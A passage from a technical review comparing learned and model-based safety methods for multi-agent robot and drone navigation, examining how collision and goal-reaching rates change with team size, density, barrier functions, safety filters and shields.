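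Tests of HJB-GNN on simulated surface vessels allow a clearer comparison. With 1,024 vessels in a square with 8 m sides, the safety rate was close to 80%. In its appendix, *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* also reports tests with the same number of vessels in a square with 32 m sides, which is one-sixteenth of the density. The safety rate there was near 100% in most cases, even though those tests included obstacles. The number of vessels alone therefore cannot explain the extra collisions in the smaller square.

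GCBF+ can also fail in a team smaller than the one it trained with. The Singapore group shows three cases with four agents and four obstacles in a 2 m by 2 m square. In two of them an agent got stuck, and in the third an agent hit an obstacle. HJB-GNN brought all the agents to their goals in the same layouts. Three chosen cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but they show that some failures are not caused by adding agents.

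In further tests, the Singapore group raised the number of obstacles from 0 to 144 while keeping the area and the number of agents (256 or 1,024) fixed. With more obstacles, GCBF+ degraded and HJB-GNN's advantage over it grew. The double-integrator agents in these tests were four times as dense as those in the GCBF+ paper's obstacle tests, which helps explain why GCBF+ degraded quickly here when over 98% of its agents had succeeded in that paper.

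### How much weight the comparison can bear

The results for both HJB-GNN and GCBF+ come from the HJB-GNN paper. It follows the vehicle models in the GCBF+ paper and gives both methods the same type of graph network, which removes two obvious sources of unfairness. But it also sets its own test areas and three-dimensional sensing radius, and people usually tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's. Its averages cover 32 random layouts. An independent group running both methods at a range of densities would provide stronger evidence.

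HJB-GNN's results depend on its settings. The researchers varied the weight on the barrier loss over a 16-fold range and tested each version with 256 agents. Raising the weight increased the safety rate from 94.5% to 98.8% but lowered the reaching rate from 98.8% to 91.9%. Raising the weight on the value-function error had the opposite effect, lowering the safety rate from 98.6% to 92.2%. The researchers call the method robust to these changes. Still, the share of agents that collided varied by a factor of about four or more across the settings of each weight, so designers still have to choose how much safety to give up for a higher reaching rate.

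Hardware tests show that the policies work on real drones in small groups, but not whether they stay safe in larger ones, because no test used more drones than training did. Zhang and colleagues flew up to 8 Crazyflies with GCBF+. Six drones swapped places without a collision in all 32 trials, and in all 8 trials among large obstacles. At 95% confidence, 32 trials without a collision are compatible with a collision in up to 9% of such flights. The HJB-GNN tests also used at most 8 drones, and one included a large moving obstacle that training had not covered.

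### What knowing the dynamics did and did not provide

GCBF+ and HJB-GNN were both trained with the exact equations of motion used in the simulations, so errors in the dynamics model cannot explain their collisions. Training with a dynamics model does not by itself prevent safety from declining in a crowd.

HJB-GNN shows why the equations cannot make up for crowded states missing from the training data. It trains its value function on 12,288 states drawn evenly from the whole permitted range, which is possible because that function ignores the neighbours. Its barrier and policy depend on the neighbours, so it trains them on runs with 8 agents.

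The large gap between GCBF+ and HJB-GNN is also a reason not to treat "model-based" methods as a single category. The two had the same equations, training size and kind of network, yet their safety rates differed by at least 18 percentage points in the densest drone test. Something else in their training must account for most of that gap. A model may still help, since two model-free methods, DGPPO and Def-MARL, declined much further in the double-integrator test. Neither GCBF+ nor HJB-GNN uses the model to check agents' actions at run time, so these results do not show how much a model would help if agents also used it that way.

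## How have methods trained without a dynamics model fared?

After training with 8 agents, DGPPO and Def-MARL, two model-free methods from the same MIT group, kept more than 98% of agents free of collisions in teams of 512 at the same density. When another group tested both methods in much denser teams, fewer than 1% of agents in the largest teams reached their goals without a collision. The tests differed most obviously in crowding, but also in the length of the runs, the amount of training and the measure of success.

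### How DGPPO learns its barrier

DGPPO measures an agent's violation of the collision constraint as 2r minus the distance to the nearest other agent, so a positive value means a collision. The constraint-value function V is the largest violation from now on if all agents keep following their current policy. Its negative, h = −V, is the smallest margin over the same period.

Suppose two agents with 2r = 0.1 pass each other in three steps and then keep moving apart. The distances change much faster than they would in a real run, which keeps the table short.

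| Step | Distance | Margin now | Smallest margin from now on (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In discrete time, the barrier condition compares two successive steps:

h(next) − h(now) + α(h(now)) ≥ 0

DGPPO uses α(h) = 0.3h, so an agent may use up at most 30% of its margin in one step. The values in the last column meet this condition because they never fall. Each step removes one margin from those still to come, and the smallest of the rest cannot be lower than before. This holds for any policy and any dynamics, and Zhang and colleagues use it to prove that h is a discrete-time barrier.

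The current margin doesn't meet the condition. It falls by two thirds in the first step, from 0.30 to 0.10, even though the agents pass each other safely. When Zhang and colleagues replaced V with the current violation in a task where agents push a package, the safety rate fell.

If the distance at step 2 is 0.08 instead of 0.13, the agents collide. The smallest margin from each step onward is then −0.02 at steps 0, 1 and 2. The barrier is therefore already negative at step 0, two steps before the collision, when the agents still have 0.30 of free space between them.

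The proof covers bad policies as well as good ones. If a policy always crashes, h is negative everywhere and certifies no states. Training therefore has to improve the policy so that h is positive in more states. At each training step, Zhang and colleagues run the team twice. In one run, every agent takes its most likely action, which supplies the data for h. In the other, the agents sample their actions at random, and training makes any actions that violate the condition less likely.

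A model-based method such as GCBF+ works out how to change an action by differentiating through the equations of motion. DGPPO uses an identity that does not involve them:

gradient of E[C] = E[ C × gradient of log π(u | x) ]

Here E is an average over sampled actions, C is the size of the violation that follows an action, and π(u | x) is the probability that the policy picks action u in state x. The gradient on the right involves only the policy network. The dynamics enter through C, which the agents observe after acting. Statisticians call this a score-function gradient.

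Suppose an agent brakes with probability p = 0.5 and otherwise coasts. Braking leads to no violation and coasting to a violation of 0.2, so the average violation is 0.2 × (1 − p), which changes by −0.2 per unit of p. A sample in which the agent brakes gives an estimate of 0 for this rate, and one in which it coasts gives 0.2 × (−1/0.5) = −0.4. Each happens half the time, so the estimates average −0.2, which is correct. The calculation doesn't require a model of what braking does, but each sample's estimate is off by 0.2, so the method needs many samples. DGPPO processes 16,384 at a time, and training took about 12 hours.

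Training must also bring the agents to their goals, and an update that makes them faster could undo one that keeps them apart. DGPPO therefore chooses the objective separately for each sample. If an action satisfies the condition, the update is based only on the task. If the action violates the condition, the update is based only on reducing the violation, with a weight that starts at 1 and doubles halfway through training and again at three quarters.

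Zhang and colleagues prove that the two kinds of update cannot interfere with each other if the policy has separate parameters for every state, like a table with one row per state. They do not claim this for neural networks, which use the same weights in all states, so some interference is possible. They also tried a stricter rule, which stops training on the task whenever the average violation over the sampled states is above zero. The resulting agents were safe but did the task badly.

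### What the theorem leaves open

The proof applies to the exact value of h, but DGPPO uses a network's estimate. In the crash example, a network that returned 0.03 instead of −0.02 at steps 0 and 1 would satisfy the condition right up to the collision.

The true value of h also depends on agents just outside sensing range, and a network trained with eight agents has learned to predict futures with at most seven other agents.

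The DGPPO paper proves that if h satisfies the barrier condition in every state of a team of N̄ agents, it also does so in every larger team. N̄ is the largest number of agents that fit within a distance of 2R + 2d from one agent, where R is the sensing range and d is the farthest an agent can move in one step. An agent R + 2d away may come into sensing range by the next step, and its action depends on others up to R farther away. Agents beyond that cannot affect the next observation.

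Zhang and colleagues do not calculate N̄ for their simulations, but their settings allow an estimate. R is 0.5, a step lasts 0.03 seconds, and an agent can move at a speed of 10 along each axis, so d is at least 0.3 and the distance is at least 1.6. More than 900 agents fit in a circle of that radius without touching. If no agent moved faster than 1, the number would be about 400. The theorem therefore covers teams of any size only once the condition has been shown to hold in a team of several hundred agents, and the training teams had 2 to 8. The theorem also assumes that agents do not physically affect one another's motion, which excludes the tasks where they push a package together.

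A separate result shows that the condition still holds when neighbours come and go if, among other requirements, the network gives zero weight to any neighbour farther away than R − 2d. At the top speed in the simulations this distance is negative, so the agent would have to ignore all its neighbours. At a speed of 1 it is 0.44, which makes the requirement much easier to meet. These requirements are only sufficient, so a network that fails them may still be safe.

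### DGPPO outside its training team

Most of DGPPO's published tests used the same number of agents as training. The main comparison had 3 agents in each of seven tasks, and DGPPO's safety rate was close to 100% with the same settings in all seven. Zhang and colleagues also trained new policies with 5 and 7 agents for a task where agents form a line, and with 2 and 4 agents for a task where they share control of a simulated cheetah's joints. These tests show that the method can be trained with teams of several sizes, but not that a trained policy stays safe when the team grows.

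The DGPPO paper reports one test above the training size. DGPPO was trained with 8 agents to reach assigned goals, then run with up to 512 at the same density. The safety rate was 100% with 8 agents, 99.2% with 16 and 98.7% with 32. From 32 to 512 agents, it stayed between 98.2% and 98.7%.

The small initial decline could have several causes. For example, agents near the edge of the area have fewer neighbours, and a larger area has a smaller share of such agents. The lack of any further decline is more informative, because if team size itself mattered much, the safety rate should have kept falling as the team grew from 32 to 512 agents.

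Even so, a rate of 98.5% means that about 8 of the 512 agents collided. The runs were also short. According to the paper's settings, they lasted 128 time steps, or just under 4 seconds, compared with 4,096 steps in the GCBF+ tests. If agents kept colliding at a constant rate, the 98.5% would fall to about 62% after 4,096 steps. The real drop would probably be smaller, because agents that have reached their goals meet fewer others, but the 98.5% still cannot be compared with rates from runs 32 times as long.

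In an ablation in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues replaced DGPPO's barrier condition with a direct limit on collisions and kept the rest of the method the same. Neither version used the equations of motion. The version without the barrier had a lower safety rate in the package-pushing task, so a barrier can help even without a dynamics model, at least at the training size. They suggest that a barrier tolerates estimation errors better because it also limits how quickly an agent may approach the boundary of the safe set.

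### InforMARL and the price of a collision

InforMARL relies on a collision penalty in its reward and has no barrier or dynamics model. In the GCBF+ tests, Zhang and colleagues trained it with 8 agents and ran it with up to 1,024. Its reaching rate stayed near 100% as the team grew, but its safety rate fell. The result depended heavily on the weight of the collision penalty.

This pattern is to be expected from a penalty, even if learning worked perfectly. Suppose the reward subtracts 10 for a collision and 1 for each second of delay. An agent can squeeze past a neighbour with a 5% risk of collision, for an expected penalty of 0.5, or go round. In open space, going round adds 0.3 seconds, so the best policy goes round. In a crowd, it adds a full second because there is less free space, so the best policy squeezes past. An agent that squeezes past ten times on its way has a 40% chance of colliding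 at least once.

Raising the penalty to 40 brings the expected penalty for squeezing past to 2, so the agent goes round unless the delay exceeds 2 seconds. This only raises the delay at which the agent accepts the risk, and a denser crowd will cause delays that long. A barrier condition has no such threshold, because saving time cannot make up for a violation, but it can still fail if the network has learned it badly.

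A very high penalty causes a different failure. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which three agents have to pass through a corridor and cover three goals. With a penalty weight of 0.02, InforMARL left one agent behind to reduce its penalties. With a weight of 0.5, the agents avoided collisions but did not try to reach the goals. Both failures occurred with the same three agents used in training, so neither required crowding.

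A weight that suits one team size may also be wrong for another. In the DGPPO paper, Zhang and colleagues trained InforMARL with a weight that increased during training. The policy trained with 5 agents was mostly safe, but one trained the same way with 7 was not. They suggest that the difference comes from sensitivity to settings. Unfamiliar neighbourhoods cannot explain it, since they trained a separate policy for each size.

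### Def-MARL and its cost budget

Def-MARL, from the paper with the corridor task, was designed to avoid having to choose a penalty weight. The usual alternative to choosing one is a multiplier that training adjusts automatically. If the limit on collisions is zero, however, the multiplier can only go up, because the number of collisions can never fall below the limit. As the multiplier grows, so do the updates to the policy, and training becomes unstable. In the official code of MAPPO-Lagrangian, a widely used method of this type, the multiplier changes so slowly that its starting value largely determines the result, which makes it close to a fixed penalty in practice.

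Def-MARL gives the team a budget z for the total cost of its task, such as time and distance from the goals. For each budget, training looks for the policy that minimises

max( worst future violation, cost − z )

The method then looks for the smallest budget at which this maximum is zero or less, so that the team can stay safe and within budget. Suppose a careful policy has a worst violation of −0.1 and a cost of 5, and a hasty one has a violation of 0.05 and a cost of 3. With a budget of 4, the careful policy scores 1 and the hasty one 0.05. Both are above zero, so the budget is too small. With a budget of 5, the careful policy scores 0 and is acceptable. The hasty one still scores 0.05, and would at any larger budget, because a lower cost can't offset a violation. Optimisation theorists call this an epigraph form.

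A single network learns the policies for all budgets. At run time, each agent uses its learned estimate of the worst future violation to find the smallest budget that still looks safe, then follows the policy for that budget. In theory, connected agents should share their budgets and all use the largest, but skipping this step made little difference in tests with 3 agents.

Def-MARL is therefore a partial exception to the argument that a model-free agent cannot check anything before it acts. Its agents can predict that a tight budget is dangerous and switch to more careful behaviour without a dynamics model. But the prediction comes from a network trained in a small team, so it may be wrong in a larger, unfamiliar group.

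Such errors matter even in small teams. Zhang and colleagues compensate for the errors by requiring the predicted violation to be below zero by a set buffer. When three agents formed a line, the safety rate was 93.4% without a buffer and 100% with the largest buffer they tried. The cost rose by about a quarter, from 0.102 to 0.127.

Def-MARL was trained with 8 agents and then tested on larger teams, with the density kept constant "to avoid distribution shift". The safety rate was 99.8% with 32 agents, 99.6% with 128 and 99.5% with 512, and the cost hardly changed. These rates are slightly better than DGPPO's, and both sets of results show that making a team much larger does little harm if the density stays the same.

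Training directly in a larger team would avoid the problem of unseen team sizes, but the researchers ran out of graphics memory with more than 16 agents because one of the networks takes the whole team's state as input during training. When they trained Def-MARL separately at each size, its performance did not decline between 8 and 16 agents.

### Both methods in a crowd

The Singapore group that designed HJB-GNN tested DGPPO and Def-MARL at higher densities, and reports the results in an appendix to *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*. Using the official code for both methods, the group trained with 8 agents and ran the policies with 32 to 320 double-integrator agents in a square with 4.5 m sides. The table gives the success rates. The density column assumes that training took place in the paper's usual square with 4 m sides, and the last column is calculated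 from the success rates.

| Agents | Density relative to training | DGPPO | Def-MARL | Successful DGPPO agents per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3 | 72.7% | 32.8% | 23 |
| 64 | 6 | 28.4% | 9.2% | 18 |
| 96 | 9 | 6.8% | 1.3% | 6 |
| 128 | 13 | 3.8% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 192 | 19 | 1.5% | 0.15% | 3 |
| 320 | 32 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 2 |

In the same test, GCBF+ still had a success rate of 74.5% with 320 agents, and HJB-GNN did better. DGPPO's success rate fell so quickly that even the number of successful agents dropped, from about 18 in a team of 64 to about 6 in a team of 96.

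The Singapore group conclude that physics-informed methods generalise much better than purely data-driven ones. They say this agrees with the DGPPO paper's remark that DGPPO is sensitive to changes in the distribution of states. This is the strongest published evidence for the claim that model-free constraints fail in larger teams, but there are several reasons to treat it with caution.

The table counts agents that both stayed safe and arrived, and the paper does not give separate safety rates for these two methods. A rate of 0.5% could mean that nearly all the agents collided or that they blocked one another and stood still. The Singapore group write in the main text of *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* that DGPPO's way of weighting safety tends to make agents overly conservative in dense settings. If so, many of the failures may be agents that stayed safe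 but never arrived, which would not be failures of the safety constraint. The group expect Def-MARL's slower response to changing neighbours to cause both deadlocks and collisions.

The two methods may also have been undertrained. The Singapore group trained them for 15,000 steps and noted that this was far more than the 1,000 it used for HJB-GNN. But steps are not comparable between a method that can differentiate through the equations of motion and one that has to estimate gradients from samples. The policies in the crowded test were trained for 7.5% of the 200,000 steps that Zhang and colleagues used in the DGPPO paper.

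The comparison also lacks a result for 8 agents at the training density, which would have shown whether the policies worked before the agents were crowded. Def-MARL's success rate was already down to 32.8% with 32 agents, although its designers had measured a safety rate of 99.8% with the same number at the original density. Much of this gap may come from the tripled density, shorter training, a stricter measure that includes reaching the goal, or the length of the runs, which last 4,096 steps in the Singapore paper.

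These problems affect the comparison between methods more than the trend within each method. The same DGPPO policy's success rate fell from 72.7% to 28.4% when the number of agents in the same area doubled from 32 to 64. GCBF+'s rate fell by only 1.3 percentage points. If each neighbour had added an equal, independent chance of failure, DGPPO's success rate with 64 agents would have been about 52%. DGPPO's success, as trained here, therefore fell more than the extra encounters alone would explain, but deadlocks could produce that pattern as easily as a constraint that stopped working.

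Guo and colleagues, who also saw DGPPO break down in larger teams, kept the area fixed too. Both groups were presenting a rival method. The favourable results for DGPPO and Def-MARL come from the methods' own designers, who kept the density constant, so no neutral group has yet tested either method across a range of densities. VSMANC, which treats the dynamics as unknown, had higher safety rates than the model-based MACBF in teams of up to 1,024 agents, so model-free methods do not always do worse than model-based ones in larger teams.

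### Does any test isolate the model?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of having a dynamics model. GCBF+ and DGPPO both use graph attention, but GCBF+ adds its network's output to a controller that already heads for the goal, whereas DGPPO has to learn to reach the goal as well. DGPPO's network also has a memory of earlier steps, and the two methods use different losses and label their data differently. Any of these differences could affect the success rate in a crowd.

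The nominal controller can also make it harder for an agent to reach its goal. In a demonstration with one agent and one large obstacle, Zhang and colleagues found that GCBF+ got stuck behind the obstacle while DGPPO went round it. They attribute this to DGPPO being trained on the total future cost, whereas GCBF+ stays as close as it can to a nominal controller that pushes straight ahead. A single layout is limited evidence, but it shows that methods trained without a dynamics model are not always worse at reaching goals.

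Def-MARL has also outperformed planners that had a dynamics model. It succeeded in all 16 flights of three small drones through a narrow corridor. A planner that ran separately on each drone succeeded in 62.5% of flights, and some of its failures were unsafe. A central planner never succeeded, because it left some of the drones on the wrong side. The shape of the cost function caused problems for both planners, and the separate ones assumed that other drones would keep their current velocity. As with the comparisons that favour models, too much else differed to attribute the result to whether a method had a dynamics model.

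A cleaner test could start from DGPPO and change only how it computes the gradient of the violation. One version would use sampled actions, as DGPPO does now, and the other would differentiate through the equations of motion, which are simple enough for the double integrator to make this easy. Both versions would have the same network, barrier and training runs, and the researchers would test each at several densities.

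In theory, training with or without the dynamics equations should produce similar policies. Both methods estimate the same gradient, except where h jumps as a neighbour comes into range, which sampling accounts for and differentiation misses. The equations reduce noise in the estimate, so their main benefit should be that the policy needs less data. Neither policy would encounter crowds while training with 8 agents. If the one trained with the equations still did much better among 320, the most likely reason would be that the other had not trained for long enough. The published comparison cannot rule this out, because it gave DGPPO less than a tenth of its usual training.

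## Do safety filters computed from the dynamics hold up in crowds?

A safety filter computed from the equations of motion can reliably keep two agents apart, but guarantees for separate pairs do not ensure safety in a crowd, because an agent with several close neighbours may have no action that satisfies the conditions for all of them. Some filters have prevented collisions in simulated teams of up to 12 agents, and the designers of one method report the same for 1,024. Other filters became unsafe in larger teams, took too long to compute, or made agents so cautious that many never reached their goals.

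### One condition for every pair

The usual approach defines a barrier for each pair of agents. For the comparison in *GCBF+*, Zhang and colleagues wrote these barriers by hand, using the squared distance between two agents and its rate of change. The condition on each barrier's rate of change is linear in both agents' controls, so a single quadratic program can enforce the conditions for all pairs at once. This centralised filter requires every agent's state, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the team size, from 28 among 8 agents to 496 among 32 and more than half a million among 1,024.

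In a decentralised filter, each agent solves a small program for itself. The pair's condition still contains both agents' controls, and neither agent knows what the other is about to do. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by splitting the condition in half. The rate of change of the pair's barrier is

h′ = F + G_i·u_i + G_j·u_j

where F is the rate if neither agent applies any control, and the G terms stand for the effect of each agent's control. Agent i has to satisfy

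G_i·u_i ≥ −½(F + αh)

and agent j has to satisfy the same inequality with its own control. Adding the two inequalities gives back the full condition.

For the pair in the corridor, 6 m apart and closing at 6 m/s, h is 0.5, F is −6 and each G is 1.5. With α = 1, each agent must brake at 1.83 m/s² or more, half of the 3.67 m/s² total found earlier. Neither agent needs to know the other's action as long as both follow the same rule. An obstacle cannot contribute its half, so an agent near one must satisfy the whole condition alone.

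An equal split can fail even when the pair has a joint solution. Suppose one agent can brake at up to 1.5 m/s² and the other at up to 2.5 m/s². Their combined limit is still 4 m/s², but an equal split requires 1.83 m/s² from each, which is more than the weaker agent can supply. Wang and colleagues proposed in 2016 that agents share the braking in proportion to their limits. The shares would then be 1.38 and 2.29 m/s², which both agents can manage.

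### Computing the best a pair can do

Choi and colleagues replace the hand-written formula with a reachability calculation. For every possible state of a pair, they compute how far apart the two agents can stay at their closest if both do their best:

V = max over both agents' actions of (min over time of the distance between them)

The barrier is V minus the required safety distance. In the corridor, the pair's best option is to brake fully, which uses up 4.5 m and leaves them 1.5 m apart. With a required distance of 1 m, the barrier is 0.5, which matches the braking formula.

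V has no simple formula for vehicles that have to turn, so Choi and colleagues compute it numerically. They describe a pair of air taxis with five variables: two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for each aircraft's speed. The computation took less than an hour on one graphics card and has to run only once, before any flight. Since V is the best achievable distance, the barrier's safe set is the largest possible for the pair. V is computed without training a network on samples, so the result for two agents does not depend on the size of a training team.

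At run time, a policy trained by reinforcement learning proposes each agent's actions, and the filter corrects both agents' actions together. Both agents solve the same program and each carries out its own part of the solution, so each has to know what the other's policy proposes. A second version, for neighbours that may not cooperate, uses the closest distance the two would reach if the neighbour behaved in the worst way. This version keeps the agent farther from its neighbour, because the agent must be able to avoid a near-collision on its own.

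### Caught between two agents

An agent can sometimes escape from either one of two others but not from both at once. Suppose agent A is standing still in the corridor, with agent B 3 m to its left and agent C 3 m to its right. B and C are both moving towards A at 2 m/s, and neither will brake. A can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in either direction, and two agents touch when their centres are 1 m apart.

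If only B were there, A could move off to the right. Matching B's speed would use up 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m of the 2 m of free space, so the barrier for this pair is 1. By symmetry, the barrier for A and C is also 1. Let u be A's acceleration to the right. With α = 1, the two conditions are

- for B: −2 + u + 1 ≥ 0, so u must be at least 1;
- for C: −2 − u + 1 ≥ 0, so u must be at most −1.

No value of u satisfies both conditions. The gap between B and C is 6 m and shrinks at 4 m/s, so after one second it is 2 m and A is touching both of them. If A moves to either side, it collides sooner, so even unlimited acceleration would not prevent a collision. With α = 2, standing still satisfies both conditions at this instant, but the conditions conflict again as soon as B and C come any closer.

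Safety filters can fail even when every agent cooperates. Choi and colleagues simulate an air taxi flying east at 110 knots with two others about 1.3 km ahead. One, slightly to the left, is crossing its path at 110 knots, and the other, to the right, is flying west at 60 knots. Every pair is inside its own safe set, and the filter keeps the eastbound and crossing taxis apart when the westbound one is absent. With all three in the air, their separations fall below the safety distance even though all three try to avoid this.

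Reachability researchers call such a state a leaky corner. It lies in every pair's safe set but outside the whole group's true safe set. One failed run does not prove that a state is a leaky corner, because another combination of manoeuvres might have worked. Computing the true set would settle the question, but this takes nine variables for three aircraft instead of five for two, so a grid with 50 values per variable would have 6.25 million times as many points.

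### At most one close neighbour

Choi and colleagues prove that an agent has no such conflict if its neighbourhood meets two requirements:

- the agent and each neighbour, taken as a pair, can avoid a near-collision if both cooperate;
- at most one neighbour is so close that the worst-case calculation no longer counts the pair as safe.

The agent coordinates with that one neighbour, and all the others can stay clear of the agent whatever it does. Agent A in the corridor does not meet the second requirement, because B and C could each speed up as fast as A can flee.

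The result is conflict-free only from one agent's point of view. Choi and colleagues state that the neighbours' manoeuvres may still interfere with one another, and that ruling this out would require analysing a combinatorial number of interactions, which remains an open problem. The guarantee therefore does not cover a crowd, even if every agent in it meets the two requirements.

Crowds also rarely meet these conditions. In the worst-case calculation for the drones in these experiments, a neighbour at least 1 m away is harmless at any relative speed. Choi and colleagues trained with 4 drones in a square with sides of 4 m. If the drones were scattered at random, any given drone would have two or more others within 1 m about 10% of the time, ignoring the walls. With 16 drones in the same square, the figure would be about 80%.

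Their method, Layered Safe MARL, uses learning to handle the unsolved part. The policy, an extension of InforMARL, receives a penalty when more than one other agent is within the conflict range and approaching. A prioritisation step picks the neighbour with the lowest barrier value, and the filter corrects the action for that pair only, so nothing enforces the condition for a second close neighbour at that moment. To keep the policy from becoming overly cautious, Choi and colleagues switch the filter on halfway through training and gradually raise the safety distance from zero.

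### Drones in two lines

Choi and colleagues compared their method with DGPPO and with a hand-written exponential barrier, which uses the equations of motion but does not account for control limits. They trained with 4 drones in a 3 m by 3 m square and tested in a 6 m by 6 m square. The table gives the share of recorded flight data in which drones were less than 0.5 m apart. Each figure comes from 25 runs.

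| Method | 4 drones, near-collisions | 8 drones, near-collisions | 8 drones, goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGPPO | 0.04% | 9.1% | 100% |
| Exponential barrier | 0% | 8.8% | 93% |
| Layered Safe MARL | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In discussing this test, Choi and colleagues point out that DGPPO is model-free and write that such methods are "vulnerable to generalization in scenarios with a large number of agents". Their table does not support that explanation very well, because the exponential barrier is model-based and did almost as badly. The exponential barrier's results also varied widely between runs, so the difference between 9.1% and 8.8% is not meaningful. The two model-based methods differ in whether the barrier accounts for the drones' limited acceleration, which seems a likelier reason for the gap between them, although only one of them also had a policy trained to avoid conflicts.

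The test also changed the density and layout along with the number of agents. The 8 drones flew in a larger square, at half the density of the 4 in training. They started in one line and had their goals in a parallel line, in random order, so many of their paths crossed, whereas the 4-drone test used random positions. Some of the increase in near-collisions must come from the layout, but the experiment cannot show how much. The 25 runs without a near-collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a near-collision in up to 11% of runs, so they do not establish the 100% guarantee that Choi and colleagues claim from this test.

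In a separate set of tests, every policy ran with the filter, and no drone broke the safety distance unless it had started too close to another. With 6 drones that had to pass through shared waypoints, a policy trained without safety information had several drones within the conflict range 21.9% of the time and passed an average of 2.11 of its 3 waypoints. For Layered Safe MARL, the figures were 15.1% and 2.42. Another variant cut conflicts to 6.9% but passed only 1.74 waypoints, so it seems to have avoided conflicts largely by flying cautiously.

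The filter can also send a drone off course. In a flight with three real Crazyflies, it kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were passing, so the drone had to approach it again. That flight took 25.29 seconds, compared with 12.95 for Layered Safe MARL.

### Air taxis that cannot stop

Air taxis are a harder test because an aircraft flying on its wings cannot stop in midair. In simulations by Choi and colleagues, the minimum speed was 60 knots, and at the normal speed of 110 knots the tightest turn had a radius of about 570 m. They trained with 4 aircraft and then simulated two high-traffic scenes over the San Francisco Bay Area. In one, 8 aircraft merged into a single corridor, and in the other, 16 aircraft flew along two crossing corridors. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

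They compared three ways of training the policy. The first used neither the filter nor the conflict penalty, the second used only the filter, and the third was the full method.

| Scene | Training | Mean travel time | Near-collisions | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, 8 aircraft | neither | 676 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging, 8 aircraft | filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging, 8 aircraft | full method | 451 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
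| Crossing, 16 aircraft | neither | 987 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing, 16 aircraft | filter only | 781 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing, 16 aircraft | full method | 661 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The full method had the shortest travel times and the fewest near-collisions in both scenes, but it did not eliminate them, even though the barrier was exact for each pair of aircraft. The percentages are shares of flight time, which makes them look small. If the researchers counted each aircraft separately, 0.056% comes to about six aircraft-seconds per run in the crossing scene.

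Fewer near-collisions did not always mean fewer conflicts. In the merging scene, the full method had more conflicts than the policy trained with no safety information, but fewer than half as many near-collisions. Being close to two aircraft is risky but does not always lead to a near-collision. In the crossing scene, training with the filter alone more than doubled the rate of near-collisions, so adding a model-based filter to training does not always make a crowd safer. Choi and colleagues did not run the same scenes with 4 aircraft, so it is unclear whether the near-collisions come from the larger teams or from these routes.

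### Hand-written filters in teams of up to 256

The GCBF+ comparison included model-based safety filters as baselines and tested them in larger teams, where density rose along with the number of agents. Zhang and colleagues could not run the centralised filter with more than 32 agents in any environment because the computation became too large. They ran the decentralised filter with up to 256 agents, a limit that came from simulating every agent on one computer. Real robots would each solve their own optimisation problem.

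The decentralised filter's results depended on α. With α = 0.1, it kept agents about as safe as GCBF+ did, but few of them reached their goals, and the share fell as the space became more crowded. With α = 1, agents approached one another faster, so the filter required more control than they could apply, and the safety rate dropped.

The corridor's braking barrier shows how strong the effect of α can be. Two agents closing at 6 m/s need not brake as long as αh is at least 6. They need only 4.5 m to stop, but they have to start braking when they are 11.5 m apart with α = 1 and 65.5 m apart with α = 0.1. Braking at 65.5 m delays agents only a little in open space, but in a crowd there is nearly always another agent within such a distance, so everyone slows down.

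With obstacles, the decentralised filters did badly for the same two reasons. They were too cautious in two dimensions, and in three dimensions they required controls that exceeded the limits. Overall, in the environments with more complex motion, GCBF+ beat the best hand-written filter by up to 20% in teams of up to 256 agents. The hand-written methods had the equations of motion at run time, but this did not give them an advantage over GCBF+, which had learned its barrier from 8 agents and ran without a filter.

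The contrast between the two model-based methods in the eight-drone test suggests that a filter whose barrier includes the acceleration limit, such as Wang and colleagues' braking barrier, might have saturated less often. These results therefore do not show the best that a hand-written filter can do.

A setting that works in one environment can also fail in another, even when the team stays the same. In *Learning Differentiable and Safe Multi-Robot Control for Generalization to Novel Environments* (2024), Sharma, Mehr and Hovakimyan tuned the function α by hand for robots among four obstacles. When they added two more obstacles, the robots did not collide, but two of them got stuck before reaching their goals.

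To address this, they use a graph neural network to set α for each robot according to its surroundings. They also add a slack variable to the quadratic program, which lets the solution violate a barrier condition in exchange for a penalty. The program then always has a solution, but for an agent caught between two others, that solution violates at least one condition.

### Predicting what the neighbours will do

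Model predictive control plans a path that avoids several neighbours at once. In the GCBF+ comparison, nearly all agents using it reached their goals at every team size tested, but collisions increased as the team grew.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the planner's weak point is that it assumes neighbours will keep their current velocity. If two agents meet head-on, for example, each plans as if the other will continue straight ahead, and both may swerve to the same side.

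An agent can instead estimate how wrong its guesses are and leave room for the error. *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties* (Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020) does this for one robot among 3 to 12 other agents, about half of which ignore everyone else. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a range as well as a prediction, learns how far each agent's motion departs from what the robot expects. The filter then has to satisfy the barrier condition for every departure within a 95% confidence region. Cheng and colleagues show that the filter can still do this by solving a quadratic program.

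In 1,000 random trials, the robot collided in 1.5% with this filter and in 15.0% with the ordinary one. Its average margin in the trials without a collision was almost the same (7.4 compared with 7.3), so it did not become noticeably more cautious. The results show that errors about the neighbours can cause most of a filter's collisions even when the robot's own dynamics are well known. Cheng and colleagues pool all the trials, from 3 to 12 agents, so the results do not show how well the filter handles crowding. Their theorem also assumes that the program has a solution, but several neighbours together can leave it without one.

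### Shields that merge

A shield is a run-time monitor that checks each proposed action against a formal rule, such as "a collision never happens", and replaces any action that could lead to a violation. A single shield for the whole team has to consider every combination of the agents' actions. Earlier work therefore divided the space into fixed regions with one shield each. Agents got stuck at the borders because the shield on one side had no information about whether the other side was free.

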